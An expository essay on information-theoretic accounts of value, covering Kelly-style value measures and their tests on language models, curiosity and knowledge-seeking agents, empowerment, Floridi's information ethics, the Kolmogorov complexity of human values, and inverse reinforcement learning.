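Cheng Qian's preprint *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) extends Kelly's result from money to any scarce resource that an agent can divide among its goals, such as energy, computing time or attention. Qian calls the parts of a goal channels. Channel i receives an amount eᵢ of the resource and has a weight kᵢ, which states how much useful work on that channel contributes to the goal. The value of an allocation has to satisfy three axioms:

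- Diminishing returns: more of the resource always adds value, but each further unit on the same channel adds less than the one before.
- Additivity: if the channels don't interact, the total value is the sum of their values.
- Scale invariance: multiplying the amount on a channel by λ changes its value by a constant that does not depend on the amount.

The last axiom determines the formula. If v(λe) = v(e) + c(λ) for every e, differentiating with respect to λ at λ = 1 gives e·v′(e) = k for some constant k, so v(e) is k·ln e plus a constant. The total value is

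V = Σ kᵢ · ln eᵢ.

Doubling the resource on a channel therefore always adds the same amount of value. Dividing a budget in proportion to the weights gives the most value. With ten units of resource and weights of 0.9 and 0.1, one channel gets nine units and the other gets one, and V is 1.978 nats. This equals ln 10 minus the entropy of the weights. Qian concludes from the entropy term that a focused goal achieves more value than a scattered one.

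This measure has familiar problems. Multiplying all the weights by a thousand leaves the best allocation unchanged but multiplies V by a thousand, so the axioms do not fix a unit. Describing a single goal of weight 1 as two equal halves lowers its best value by one bit, although nothing about the agent has changed. If any channel with positive weight receives nothing, V is minus infinity, however well the other channels do.

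Qian offers a second argument for the logarithm, based on the growth of a resource that the agent reinvests. Qian acknowledges that this argument is related to the scale axiom, and that a similar axiom about adding to the resource instead of multiplying it would have produced a linear formula, but also writes in an appendix that the two arguments share no premises. The arguments also agree less closely than they seem to, because their weights have different meanings. In the first argument the weights represent what the agent wants, while in the growth argument they are the probabilities of events. An agent that wants only A would put its whole budget on A by the first formula, whereas a bettor who knows that A comes up 90% of the time puts 90% on it, whatever the bettor wants. Ortega and Braun's reward also made it difficult to distinguish what an agent wants from what is likely to happen.

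### Potential minus model error

Qian's capacity theorem states that if an agent's gains in one round become its resources in the next, perceiving the world X through a channel Y can raise its growth rate by at most I(X; Y). Qian describes the theorem as generalized Kelly and credits Barron and Cover with the bound. Qian's new claim is that the theorem applies to agents in general, because an agent that achieves its goals earns more budget, trust or computing power. Many agents do, but a thermostat gains no resources by keeping a room at the right temperature.

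A second result covers agents with wrong beliefs. Let q be the true probabilities, p the agent's beliefs and r the probabilities implied by the odds. An agent that bets according to its beliefs has a growth rate of

G = Σ q(x) · log₂ (p(x)/r(x)) = D(q‖r) − D(q‖p).

The first divergence is the growth available to an agent with a perfect model, and the second is the loss from model error. For a bettor who receives the 90% tip, the available growth is 0.531 bits per round. If the bettor believes the tip is right 99% of the time, growth falls to 0.323 bits. At 99.9% it is almost zero, and at 99.99% the bettor loses 0.329 bits per round, because each wrong tip then leaves the bettor with almost no money.

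Qian calls this the Second Law of Value and equates the loss with misalignment. But the formula measures only false beliefs. An agent with harmful goals and accurate beliefs has no loss, and its resources grow as fast as its information allows. People who worry about misaligned AI usually have such an agent in mind.

### Tests on language models

Qian tested the formulas on language models that ran on a local computer. The first test gave four models, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters, 100 questions that each had one correct action out of seven. The correct action represented the state of the world, and the model's answer represented its perception of that state. Qian used 48 of the questions to estimate how likely each action was to be correct given each answer, then calculated how fast a bettor using those estimates would have grown its capital on the other 52. The 7-billion-parameter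 model had the highest accuracy (96%), mutual information (1.779 nats) and growth (1.423 nats). The larger 8-billion-parameter model was lower on all three, at 86%, 1.513 nats and 1.109 nats.

Qian fixed the predictions and success criteria before running a larger test. Ten models from five families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, answered 240 questions in each of three tasks: classifying users' requests by intent, answering multiple-choice questions, and classifying texts by topic. Across the 30 model-task pairs, the rank correlation between mutual information and accuracy was 0.977. Growth on new questions rose by 0.935 nats for each nat of mutual information (95% confidence interval 0.915 to 0.954).

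Qian also tested six models of up to 3 billion parameters on other kinds of task. To keep the set of possible answers small, Qian reduced each result to a remainder, for example by dividing the answer to a school mathematics problem by four. The slopes were 0.936 for mathematics, 1.023 for tracing the steps of a simple machine and 1.133 for writing code. When Qian combined these results with 24 points from the earlier areas, the slope was 0.953. The results met 11 of 12 criteria. The exception was the rank correlation between information and accuracy on the code task, which was 0.429, with a confidence interval from −0.43 to 1. All six models were right between 35% and 47% of the time, so there was little difference in accuracy to detect, and the computer didn't have enough memory to run the larger models on this task.

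Qian also used the theory to decide which model should answer each question, by comparing each model's mutual information with the tokens or computation it used. When tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) were limited, this method tied with a router that sent each question to the model that was most accurate in that question's area. In an analysis added after seeing the results, Qian limited computation instead. The method then beat that router but only tied with one that chose models by accuracy per unit of computation, so an engineer could have made the same choices without the theory.

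### How surprising is a slope near one?

The growth rates in these tests do not come from anything that grew. No model placed a bet or received more resources after a correct answer. Qian's program took a table of correct and given answers and calculated what a bettor would have earned, and it calculated the mutual information from the same kind of table. If both calculations use the same questions, the growth rate is

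Σ p(x, y) · ln [p(x|y)/p(x)],

which is the definition of mutual information. Qian acknowledges that the two are then identical by arithmetic and counts only the results on new questions as evidence.

The new questions came from the same source as the old ones, so a model that confused two answers on the first set usually confused them on the second. The bettor's growth should therefore be close to the mutual information, minus a loss from estimating probabilities with few examples. In the first test, that loss was between 0.32 and 0.40 nats for all four models, and subtracting nearly the same amount from every point leaves the slope near one. A barometer that sorts days into wet and dry would give the same result if it were equally reliable in both halves of the data, so the test is weak evidence for a law about agents. It is still a useful check on the calculation, because a slope far from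 one would have meant a bad estimate or a change in the questions.

Qian's criterion for success was also lenient, since it required only that the slope's confidence interval exclude zero. The theorem predicts a slope of one, which the intervals around 0.935 and 0.953 both exclude. Estimation error probably explains the gap. The second slope does not independently confirm the first, because more than half of its 42 points came from the data used to estimate the first.

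The correlation of 0.977 has a similar explanation. Accuracy and mutual information both describe how closely the answers match the correct ones, and if mistakes are spread evenly, one determines the other. For two equally likely answers, an accuracy of 70% gives 0.119 bits and an accuracy of 90% gives 0.531 bits. Models with very different accuracies should therefore appear in nearly the same order on both measures, while models with similar accuracies may not, as happened with code. A model that always swapped the two labels would have an accuracy of zero but the highest possible mutual information.

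The tests of overconfidence depend even more on the experimenter. The models did not report how confident they were. Qian constructed overconfident beliefs from their answers, and these beliefs led to losses, reaching 11 to 14 nats per question for the weakest models. The size of a loss depends on how much probability the constructed beliefs leave for mistakes, as the comparison of 99.9% and 99.99% for the switch shows.

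### Agents that bet, and goals that drift

In a later experiment, copies of Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, competed for a shared pool of resources. Differences in their growth matched differences in their information to within 0.046 nats. In one condition, each of two signals was worthless alone, but together they revealed one bit, or 0.693 nats. The agents worked this out, and having both signals was worth 0.62 nats more than the sum of their separate values. This result is better evidence than the slopes because the agents could have failed to combine the signals or to bet in proportion to the probabilities. The result shows that a capable model can follow Kelly's strategy, but no betting experiment can settle whether the resulting growth should be called value.

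The same experiment tested a law about alignment. Qian imagines many agents with different goals, which a controller pulls towards a target k* with strength γ. Agents whose goals bring in more resources also gain influence. If V is the spread of the goals (a covariance matrix) and g is the direction in which changing a goal brings in the most resources, the average goal k moves according to

dk/dt = −γ(k − k*) + V·g.

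It comes to rest when the two terms cancel, at a distance of ‖V·g‖/γ from the target. Qian concludes that removing the incentive g is better than increasing the control γ, since control opposes the drift without removing its cause. But in all 72 runs, the agents' goals became too similar for the law to apply, and smaller models had not tested it either, for other reasons. Qian therefore keeps the law only as a mathematical result. Qian also reports, as an exploratory observation, that in some runs reducing the incentive brought every population to the target, while stronger control had no effect.

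### Errors and excluded goals

The first four versions of the preprint also claimed that the growth rates of several agents could not add up to more than the entropy of the world they observe. Two bettors who both receive perfect tips about the switch are a counterexample. Each gains one bit per round, for a total of two, but the position of the switch has an entropy of only one bit. The fifth version withdraws the claim and instead bounds the growth of agents that pool their resources and information. Its limitations section still reports that the agents' combined growth obeyed the old limit. It also states that nobody has independently replicated the experiments. There appears to be no published response to the preprint so far.

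Qian excludes three common kinds of goal from the theory: all-or-nothing goals, goals an agent can have enough of, and goals that lead it to seek risk. Suppose a bettor has $10, needs $20 for a train ticket tonight, and can bet once on the switch with the 90% tip. Staking everything gives a 90% chance of buying the ticket. Kelly's stake of 80% maximizes the growth rate but leaves the bettor with either $18 or $2, neither of which is enough for the ticket.

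## Agents that value information itself

Kelly's gambler values a tip only for the money it helps him win. Several researchers have designed agents that are rewarded for information itself, or for being able to pass it on to the world. Such an agent needs no conversion rate between utility and bits, because its utility is already measured in bits.

### Reward for compression progress

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes an agent that stores everything it observes and keeps looking for shorter ways to describe this history. Let l(p) be the length in bits of a program p that reproduces the history. When the agent replaces an old program with a better one, the simplest version of its reward is

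r = l(p_old) − l(p_new),

where both programs must reproduce the same history. The reward is the number of bits that the new program saves.

Suppose the agent has looked at the switch 100 times and found it at A 90 times. If it treats the positions as equally likely, its record takes 100 bits. A code built for odds of 9 to 1 takes 46.9 bits, plus a few bits to state the odds, so the agent's reward for discovering the odds is about 50 bits. After that, each new observation adds about 0.469 bits to the record and brings no reward, because the code has stopped improving. The agent would have received the same reward if the switch had been at B 90 times.

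According to Schmidhuber, the shorter an observer's description of something is, the more beautiful the observer finds it. It interests the observer only while that description is getting shorter. A song somebody has just heard ten times in a row is too predictable to be interesting, while one with a completely unfamiliar rhythm and tonality may seem too irregular to learn. An unusually large reduction in description length is a discovery. For example, Newton's law of gravity shortened the description of every falling apple.

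This agent would leave the dark room that was a problem for the free-energy principle, since it would soon have nothing left to learn there. It would also leave a screen of white noise, which it can never learn to compress. Schmidhuber's first design, from 1990, rewarded the agent for its prediction errors, on the assumption that large errors meant there was something to learn. That agent could keep watching white noise forever, because its errors would stay large. In 1991, he began rewarding improvements in the predictor instead.

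What counts as noise depends on the learner. A short program can generate all the digits of π, but a learner that only counts how often one digit follows another will never predict them better than chance, so π is as boring to it as white noise. The number of bits also depends on what the designer wants from a program. Schmidhuber mentions a variant that adds the logarithm of the program's running time to its length, so halving the time is worth exactly one bit.

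### A world with one random state

In *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments* (1995), Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tested an early version of this idea in a world with ten states and ten actions. In nine of the states, nine actions left the agent where it was and the tenth moved it to the next state. In the last state, every action sent it to a state chosen at random. The agent estimated the probabilities of these moves by counting, and its reward was how much each observation changed the entropy of its estimates.

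The agent eventually learned to head for the random state, because it could learn little from the others. At first this strategy did badly. After 1,024 steps, the total KL divergence between the true probabilities and the agent's estimates was 67.7, compared with 3.0 for an agent that moved at random. By 16,384 steps, the curious agent had the lower divergence, 2.4 against 4.1, and after 262,144 steps the figures were 0.35 and 1.07.

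The advantage was greater in a world with 100 states and 100 actions, where the true probabilities had a total entropy of 460.5 nats, or 664 bits. The curious agent took 26 million steps to bring the entropy of its estimates to 459 nats, while random exploration took 1.6 billion.

An agent that keeps returning to a random state doesn't have the noise problem, because it can learn the probabilities of where its moves from that state will lead, even though nobody can predict the next one. After many tries, the reward from an action falls in proportion to 1/c, where c is the number of times the agent has tried it. The reward never quite reaches zero, because chance keeps shifting the agent's estimates a little.

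### Knowledge-seeking agents

Orseau, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed an agent with no teacher and no outside reward, whose only goal is to explore its world completely. The agent has a list of hypotheses ν about its environment and gives each a weight w(ν), which is its probability. In the most ambitious version, the list contains every computable environment, and the weight depends on the length K of the shortest program for that environment, as 2^(−K). The agent gives an observation e the probability

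ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e).

One way to reward knowledge is to pay the agent −log₂ ξ(e), the information content of what it observes. This is Ortega and Braun's reward with the sign reversed, so the agent seeks out the surprises that their agent would count as losses. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, instead define an agent that tries to learn which environment is real. Its reward is

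H(w before the observation) − H(w after it),

the fall in the entropy of its beliefs. The expected reward is Σ w(ν)·D(ν‖ξ), which is large when the hypotheses make predictions that differ from the agent's overall prediction.

Suppose a lever sets the switch either to A 90% of the time or to B 90% of the time, and the agent considers the two hypotheses equally likely. It expects each position with probability one half, so the first reward for a single pull is one bit. The second reward averages 0.531 bits. The other 0.469 bits are noise, which would remain even if the agent knew which kind of lever it had. After many pulls the agent knows this, but the first reward still averages 0.469 bits per pull. The second reward falls towards zero, and its expected total cannot exceed the one bit of information about the lever that the agent lacked at the start.

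According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the two agents behave alike if every hypothesis is deterministic, because then an observation can be surprising only if the agent is unsure which hypothesis is true. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that both are asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments. Noise in the environment, however, distracts the surprise-seeking agent.

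Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, built simplified versions of both agents for small grids, where an agent senses little more than which neighbouring squares are walls. In one demonstration, a square produces random observations. Surprise-seeking agents stay to watch it and don't explore the rest of the grid, while the agent that seeks information about its environment ignores the square and explores normally.

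Orseau and colleagues proved that their agent does not treat noise as information and that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. It also avoids traps it could not escape. A situation counts as a trap if it cuts the agent off from things it could have learned, even if it does the agent no harm.

This reward is always measured in bits, but the amount depends on the agent's initial beliefs. If the agent is already 90% sure which lever it has, it can expect to gain only 0.469 bits from finding out. Two scientists with different initial beliefs could therefore run the same experiment, get the same result and disagree about how many bits it was worth.

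### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced a measure in 2005 that values influence instead of learning. The empowerment of an agent in state s is

E(s) = max I(A; S′),

where A is the agent's action, or a sequence of actions, and S′ is what its sensors register afterwards. The maximum is over all the ways in which the agent could choose its actions. This is the capacity of a channel, Shannon's limit on reliable communication. Here the agent is the sender, the world is the channel, and the agent's own later sensations are what comes out.

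Suppose a switch obeys its operator 90% of the time, whichever position the operator chooses. If the operator chooses A half the time, the mutual information between the choice and the resulting position is 0.531 bits, as it was for the bettor's 90% tip. An operator who chose A 80% of the time would transmit only 0.358 bits, and one who always chose A would transmit none. Choosing each position half the time maximizes the mutual information, so the empowerment is 0.531 bits, regardless of which position anyone prefers.

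Empowerment measures how much influence the operator has. If a switch ends up at A 90% of the time whatever the operator does, an operator who wants A will be just as satisfied, and the KL divergence from the baseline is still 0.531 bits, but the operator's empowerment is zero. Adding a second button for A to the original switch leaves empowerment at 0.531 bits, because the extra button makes nothing new possible, although it reduced the goal-directedness score to 0.216 bits.

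To be empowered, an agent must also be able to sense its influence. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) gives the example of a robot that can push a box but can't detect where the box is, so pushing it adds nothing to the robot's empowerment. White noise adds nothing either, because the agent can't affect it.

When the results of actions are certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. In a corridor of five squares, an agent that can step left, step right or stay put can reach any square from the middle in two moves, which gives it log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. From either end it can reach only three squares, or 1.58 bits. An agent that maximizes empowerment will therefore walk to the middle and stay there, even if there is food at one end.

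Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, propose empowerment as a measure of how prepared an agent is. They think most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open and without working out how their lives would go in each case, because people like to be prepared. An agent can compute its empowerment from its immediate surroundings, and the same formula applies to money in a bank account, a chimpanzee's social status and the sugar around a bacterium. An agent with zero empowerment has no influence it can perceive, which they consider equivalent to death.

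Empowerment complements curiosity because it doesn't reward exploration. The agent in the corridor knows exactly how the corridor works and still has a reason to prefer the middle. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) relates the measure to Oesterreich's earlier proposal that agents should act so that different actions lead to perceivably different outcomes. Empowerment is hard to compute because the agent has to search for the best distribution over its actions in every state. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) says the usual algorithm takes too much computation for a robot to run as it moves, and proposes a faster one.

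### Empowerment of groups and of people beside robots

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) applies empowerment to groups of agents with continuous movements. If a sensor could read a position with perfect accuracy, the position could carry unlimited information and empowerment could be infinite, so the paper adds random noise to the sensor. The method also lets the designer choose which features of the future the agent seeks to control.

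Both choices affect the number of bits. For a single position, with normally distributed actions and noise, the standard formula for capacity is

½ · log₂(1 + S/N),

where S is the variance that the agent's actions can produce and N is the variance of the noise. If S is 15 times N, the agent has 2 bits of empowerment. Halving the typical error of the sensor divides N by four and gives the agent 2.97 bits, although its power to move things hasn't changed.

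*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) measures the influence of a person who shares an environment with a robot. The person can react to events, so the formula uses directed information, which counts only what earlier and current actions contribute to each new state. The result, in bits, covers a period of T steps and cannot exceed T times the logarithm of the number of actions available at each step. The paper compares this with log₂ N, the entropy of a goal that is equally likely to be any of N possibilities.

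For example, a person with one of eight possible goals needs 3 bits to specify it. Three steps with a switch that always works would provide those 3 bits. If the robot interferes so that each step works 90% of the time, the three steps provide only 1.59 bits, and the person can't reliably steer towards their goal. But having enough bits doesn't guarantee success. Capacity describes what good coding can achieve over many uses, and the formula doesn't include the person's goals, so the bits might come from choices they don't care about.

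### What the information is about

A panel with ten independent lamps gives somebody who can see them 10 bits of empowerment, while a button that calls an ambulance gives them 1 bit. An agent that valued only empowerment would choose the lamps over the button. Likewise, a knowledge-seeking agent gains one bit by settling a question with two equally likely answers, whether the question is about the cause of a disease or the colour of a pebble. Neither formula has a term for suffering, so an experiment that hurts somebody scores no lower than a harmless one with the same expected information gain.

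A designer can direct an agent towards what matters by limiting what it senses or which hypotheses it considers. An agent whose sensors register only whether patients recover would prefer the ambulance button. But then the choice of sensors reflects the designer's values, and the number of bits measures only the agent's influence over whatever the designer chose.

This objection is strongest against treating information as a final value, which most of these proposals do not do. Salge and colleagues call empowerment a proxy for an organism's future fitness and apply it to organisms that currently have no specific goal. Schmidhuber writes that the real goal of many cognitive systems is to solve problems set from outside. He favors building in curiosity because outside rewards are often rare and a better model of the world usually helps to find them, though he sets aside the possibility that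 curiosity will harm the agent. Storck and colleagues report that exploration speeds up the collection of ordinary reward in one environment and slows it down in another.

An agent that receives both outside reward and reward for information needs a conversion rate between them, as in active inference. Schmidhuber suggests adding the two, so whoever scales the outside reward sets the rate. Aslanides and colleagues describe a method called BayesExp that doesn't add them. Its agent pursues outside reward until the information it expects to gain by exploring exceeds a threshold, then explores for a while. The designer sets the threshold, which falls over time.

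Psychologists use the same quantities to describe people. In experiments, models that reward information gain, learning progress or empowerment have described well how participants explore. These results are evidence about what motivates people, but they can't show whether people want information for its own sake or because wanting it usually brings other benefits.

Orseau's agent is the clearest case of an agent that values information for its own sake. If its list of hypotheses is finite, it can eventually run out of things to learn from its observations. From then on, every future has the same value to it, including one in which it is destroyed.

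### Floridi's information ethics

The philosopher Luciano Floridi regards everything, from people to rocks, as an informational object that has some value simply because it exists. He calls the whole environment of these objects the infosphere. Brey (2008), a critic of the theory, summarizes the duties Floridi derives from this view: not to cause entropy in the infosphere, to prevent it, to remove it, and to help informational objects flourish.

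Floridi uses "entropy" to mean any destruction, corruption or impoverishment of informational objects, which differs from Shannon's meaning and explicitly excludes the thermodynamic one. He considers this entropy an evil, but gives no formula for it and doesn't measure it in bits. Suppose a disk contains a library whose text nobody could have predicted. Overwriting the disk with zeros reduces the Shannon entropy of its contents to zero, while overwriting it with random digits makes the Shannon entropy as high as it can be. Both destroy every book, so both increase entropy in Floridi's sense.

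Brey objected that the theory makes a human being as valuable as a vat of toxic waste, since both are informational objects, and that anything that made the human more valuable would have to come from outside the theory. Floridi (2008), in *Information Ethics*, replied that the value he gives every object is minimal and that other considerations can easily override it. He points out that all physical things are extended in space, yet they are not all the same size. Destroying something can even be a duty, just as environmental ethics sometimes requires culling animals.

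The reply refutes the charge that everything has equal value, but it doesn't specify how much value each thing has. Someone who must choose between a person and a vat of waste needs to know whose value overrides the other's, and they can't work that out from the minimal value that both share. Floridi answers that basic principles are a great help with practical problems, and he compares his theory to environmental ethics, which he says rests on the value of life and the absence of suffering. But those two values already distinguish a person from a vat. Floridi considers entropy more fundamental than suffering, so in his theory pain is an evil only if it counts as a kind of damage to the person.

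Brey also asked why we should start valuing things that people don't normally value for themselves. Floridi thinks the burden of proof falls on those who would deny such things value. He argues that what people normally value is a poor guide, because they once denied the value of slaves, women and foreigners. He would treat everything as worthy of respect until "proven guilty", and he doubts that anyone needs a good reason to begin loving something. The history is a fair warning against relying on custom, but it doesn't show that we can respect pebbles without giving up something else, because time spent preserving one object can't be spent on another.

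Philosophers also disagree about whether informational objects really exist. Brey argued that a thing's intrinsic value can't depend on how an observer chooses to describe it. Floridi replied that we also choose to describe water by its chemical composition for a purpose, and water is still H₂O. Capurro, in *On Floridi's Metaphysical Foundation of Information Ecology*, dismisses the infosphere as "nothing but a Platonic phantasy". Floridi would accept part of that description, since he presents his theory as an updated version of Plato's view that goodness and being are intimately connected, with information in place of being. He adds that a view can agree with Plato's and still be mistaken.

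## How many bits it takes to state a value system

Value systems also differ in how long they take to state. "Keep the switch at A" is shorter than a full account of what makes a friendship good. One can measure this length in bits by writing the utility function as a computer program and counting the program's binary digits.

### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x in a fixed programming language. A short loop prints a million zeros, so that string has low complexity. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because it has no pattern that would allow a much shorter program. The complexity of a utility function is the length of the shortest program that takes an outcome and prints its utility. *Algorithmic Information Theory* shows that the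 average complexity of randomly generated strings equals their Shannon entropy to within a constant, so both measures can be expressed in bits.

Many utility functions represent the same preferences, so it makes sense to count the length of the shortest program that computes any one of them. Otherwise, multiplying all utilities by a number with a million patternless digits would add over three million bits without changing what the agent wants. The length then does not depend on the scale of utility, only on the preferences and how precisely one states the ratios between utility differences. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, stating Bangkok's utility to the nearest thousandth takes about 10 bits, and stating it exactly could take infinitely many.

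No program can compute K for every string. If one could, a second program, V, could use it to search through all strings in order until it found one with a complexity greater than V's own length, then print that string and stop. If V were 5,000 bits long, it would print a string that no program of 5,000 bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. Compressing a file gives an upper limit on its complexity, but no general method can determine how far below that limit the true value is.

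The length also depends on the programming language. If a translator of c bits allows programs written in language 2 to run in language 1, then

K₁(x) ≤ K₂(x) + c

for every x. A translator of 10,000 bits changes the length of a billion-bit object by at most 0.001%, but it can overwhelm the length of a short goal. In a language with a word for diamonds and none for paperclips, wanting diamonds is the simpler goal, and in a language with the opposite vocabulary, wanting paperclips is.

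In the switch example, if the language can already refer to the two positions, stating which one is wanted takes one bit, whether it is A or B. In a language that refers only to atoms, the program would first have to locate the switch, and that part could be thousands of times longer than the part that chooses between A and B.

### Length, difficulty and worth

A value system that takes many bits to state can still be easy to satisfy. Suppose there are 1,000 switches, each at A or B with equal probability at baseline. One agent wants any arrangement except a particular one, which somebody chose by tossing a coin 1,000 times. Its goal takes about 1,000 bits to state, but the agent can do nothing and still be almost certain to get what it wants. Another agent wants every switch at A. Its goal takes only a few words to state, but the baseline probability of success is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so success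 counts as 1,000 bits of optimization power.

A value system can be longer without being more valuable. Suppose a doctor who wants her patients to recover also comes to want a million pebbles in an order fixed by coin tosses. Her value system is now at least a million bits longer, but her patients are no better off. A value system also has almost the same length as its exact opposite, because a short instruction can reverse the sign of every utility. A wish to cure people therefore takes almost the same number of bits to state as a wish to make them ill.

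### The complexity of human values

Yudkowsky's complexity-of-value thesis is that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity. Arbital's *Complexity of value* explains that a programmer who wanted an AI to do the right thing without learning anything further from people would have to put a large amount of data into its utility function, whereas a utility function that maximizes the number of diamonds might need comparatively little.

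The first argument starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. These don't seem to reduce to one another. A system that cared only about happiness might give people a little more freedom if it could do nothing else for them. But a powerful one would produce more happiness by making large numbers of brains and keeping them as happy as possible, whether or not they were free.

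The second argument compares values with factual reasoning. Natural selection shaped human minds to find fruit and avoid snakes, yet people later worked out general relativity. Arbital's explanation is that all factual questions share a simple core, which is to prefer simple hypotheses and revise them to fit the evidence. If values have no such core, a system that answers many moral questions well may still fail on the next one.

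The third argument is that most long strings have no short description, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Arbital states that fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes, but that figure is for a saving of ten bits. For a saving of ten bytes, or 80 bits, the figure is fewer than 1 in 2⁷⁹. Both figures apply to strings chosen at random, and human values were not chosen that way. Like the digits of π, they might look patternless and still have a short program. The argument shows only that a short formula would be surprising if values were an arbitrary list, and whether they are is the point in dispute. Arbital accepts that there is no general proof and also relies on failed attempts at a short formula, such as Bentham's reduction of all value to pleasure and Schmidhuber's reduction to compression.

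Frankena's list makes it plausible that human values would not fit on a page of code, though it gives no estimate of their length. The thesis also needs a limit on computing time because, as Arbital concedes, a very small program might identify human values by rerunning evolution until something like humanity appeared. Arbital excludes such programs because they would take unrealistic amounts of computation and create and discard billions of thinking beings.

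A companion thesis is that values are fragile, so a small error in stating them could lose most of what matters. The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* gives the example of a future with all human values except novelty, which might consist of people replaying a single perfect experience forever. It compares this to dialling nine of the ten digits of a friend's phone number correctly, which doesn't connect you to somebody 90% similar to your friend. *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* objects that knowledge of how to treat people well is not like a phone number. In medicine or parenting, most mistakes do minor harm and only a few are quickly fatal.

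Both can be right, because how much value an error destroys depends on which bits are wrong, not just how many. Changing the last digit of Bangkok's utility hardly matters, but changing the one bit that sets the sign of a utility function reverses every preference.

### What fits in the genome

The main argument for an upper limit is that anything inborn must fit in the genome. *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* argues that with unlimited computing power, one could simulate people from their genome and some facts about their environment, then study what they want. Human values would then be no more complex than the genome, apart from what history and culture contribute.

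The human genome has about three billion base pairs at two bits each, or 750 megabytes, but much of it appears to do nothing. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands, Meader and colleagues, 2014) estimates that natural selection protects 8.2% of the genome from change, or about 61 megabytes. A later estimate of 13%, cited in *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease*, comes to about 98 megabytes. These figures cover the whole body, so the part that concerns values must be smaller.

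Yudkowsky gave a lower figure, 25 megabytes, in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. He reasoned that selection in mammals supplies about one bit per generation and that about one base in 10⁸ is copied wrongly, so selection could maintain at most 10⁸ meaningful bases. His simulation did not reproduce the result, and he advised readers not to cite the calculation.

Even 25 megabytes is much more than a page of code, so the genome argument doesn't refute the complexity thesis. The genome's size also limits only what is inborn. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) puts the genome at roughly 10⁹ bits and a full list of the connections in the human cortex at 10¹⁵ or more. The genome must therefore contain rules for wiring a brain instead of a list of connections.

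Such rules can still specify skills. Shuvaev and colleagues trained a small artificial network to generate the connections of a network 322 times larger that recognizes handwritten digits. The large network was right 94% of the time before any further training, compared with about 98% for a fully trained one. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) gives an example from animals. Different species of deer mice dig different kinds of burrow, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

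It is less clear how genes could specify a value that depends on a learned concept. Alex Turner argues in *human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* that genes can attach a detector to the retina because its cells are in predictable places. But people learn the concept of death, and it probably ends up in a different place in each brain, so genes can't simply attach fear to that concept. One commenter replied that animals regulated hunger and other bodily states long before they had complex brains, and that genes can use those older signals to direct what a brain learns to want.

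Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, proposes in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* that over 90% of the brain by volume learns from scratch, while an inborn part, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, steers it. His preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) traces compassion, spite and the sense of justice to inborn reactions in the steering part.

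If this is right, "the length of human values" could mean the length of the inborn rules, which have to fit in the genome, or the length of an adult's values, which also depend on decades of experience and so can include information that isn't in the genome. Yudkowsky made the same point about brains in general when he defended his figure of 25 megabytes.

The length also depends on what the reader of the description already knows. *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* gives a rough guess of 10⁸ to 10¹² bytes, based partly on how many books it would take to teach someone to look after zoo animals, children or people in general. Those books are written for readers who already understand a great deal. A system already trained on internet text might need far fewer additional bits.

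### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Instead of writing a value system down, one can try to infer it from an agent's behaviour, which computer scientists call inverse reinforcement learning. Many goals fit any finite record of behaviour, so the observer needs a way to choose among them. An obvious one is Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Its formal version weights a hypothesis of K bits by 2^(−K), as Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent does, so a hypothesis ten bits longer than another starts out 1,024 times less probable.

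Suppose an agent sets a switch to A every day for 20 days. It may want A, or it may want A for 20 days and B from then on. Both goals fit the record, but the second takes more bits to state because it has to include the date of the change, so Occam's razor favours the first.

Inferring an agent's values from its actions works if the agent is good at getting what it wants. People make systematic mistakes, so an observer has to infer both what they want and how they turn wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a preference for simplicity can't separate the two.

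### Planner and reward

Armstrong and Mindermann represent an agent's behaviour by its policy π, which gives the action the agent takes in every situation. They split the policy into a reward function R, which is what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's skill and biases. A pair fits the agent if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer knows the whole policy, so further observation can't help.

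Any reward function then fits, because some planner always ignores its reward and produces π. For example, suppose the switch agent wants A and sets the switch to A when rested, but mistakenly sets it to B when tired. The five pairs of planner and reward function below all fit this behaviour. Each is listed with the switch position that a helper who believed it would choose for the agent.

| Planner | Reward | Helper's choice when the agent is rested | Helper's choice when the agent is tired |
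|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the better position when rested, the worse one when tired | A is better | A | A |
| Follows π whatever the reward | Always 0 | Either | Either |
| Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, otherwise 0 | A | B |
| Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, otherwise 0 | B | A |
| Picks the worse position when rested, the better one when tired | B is better | B | B |

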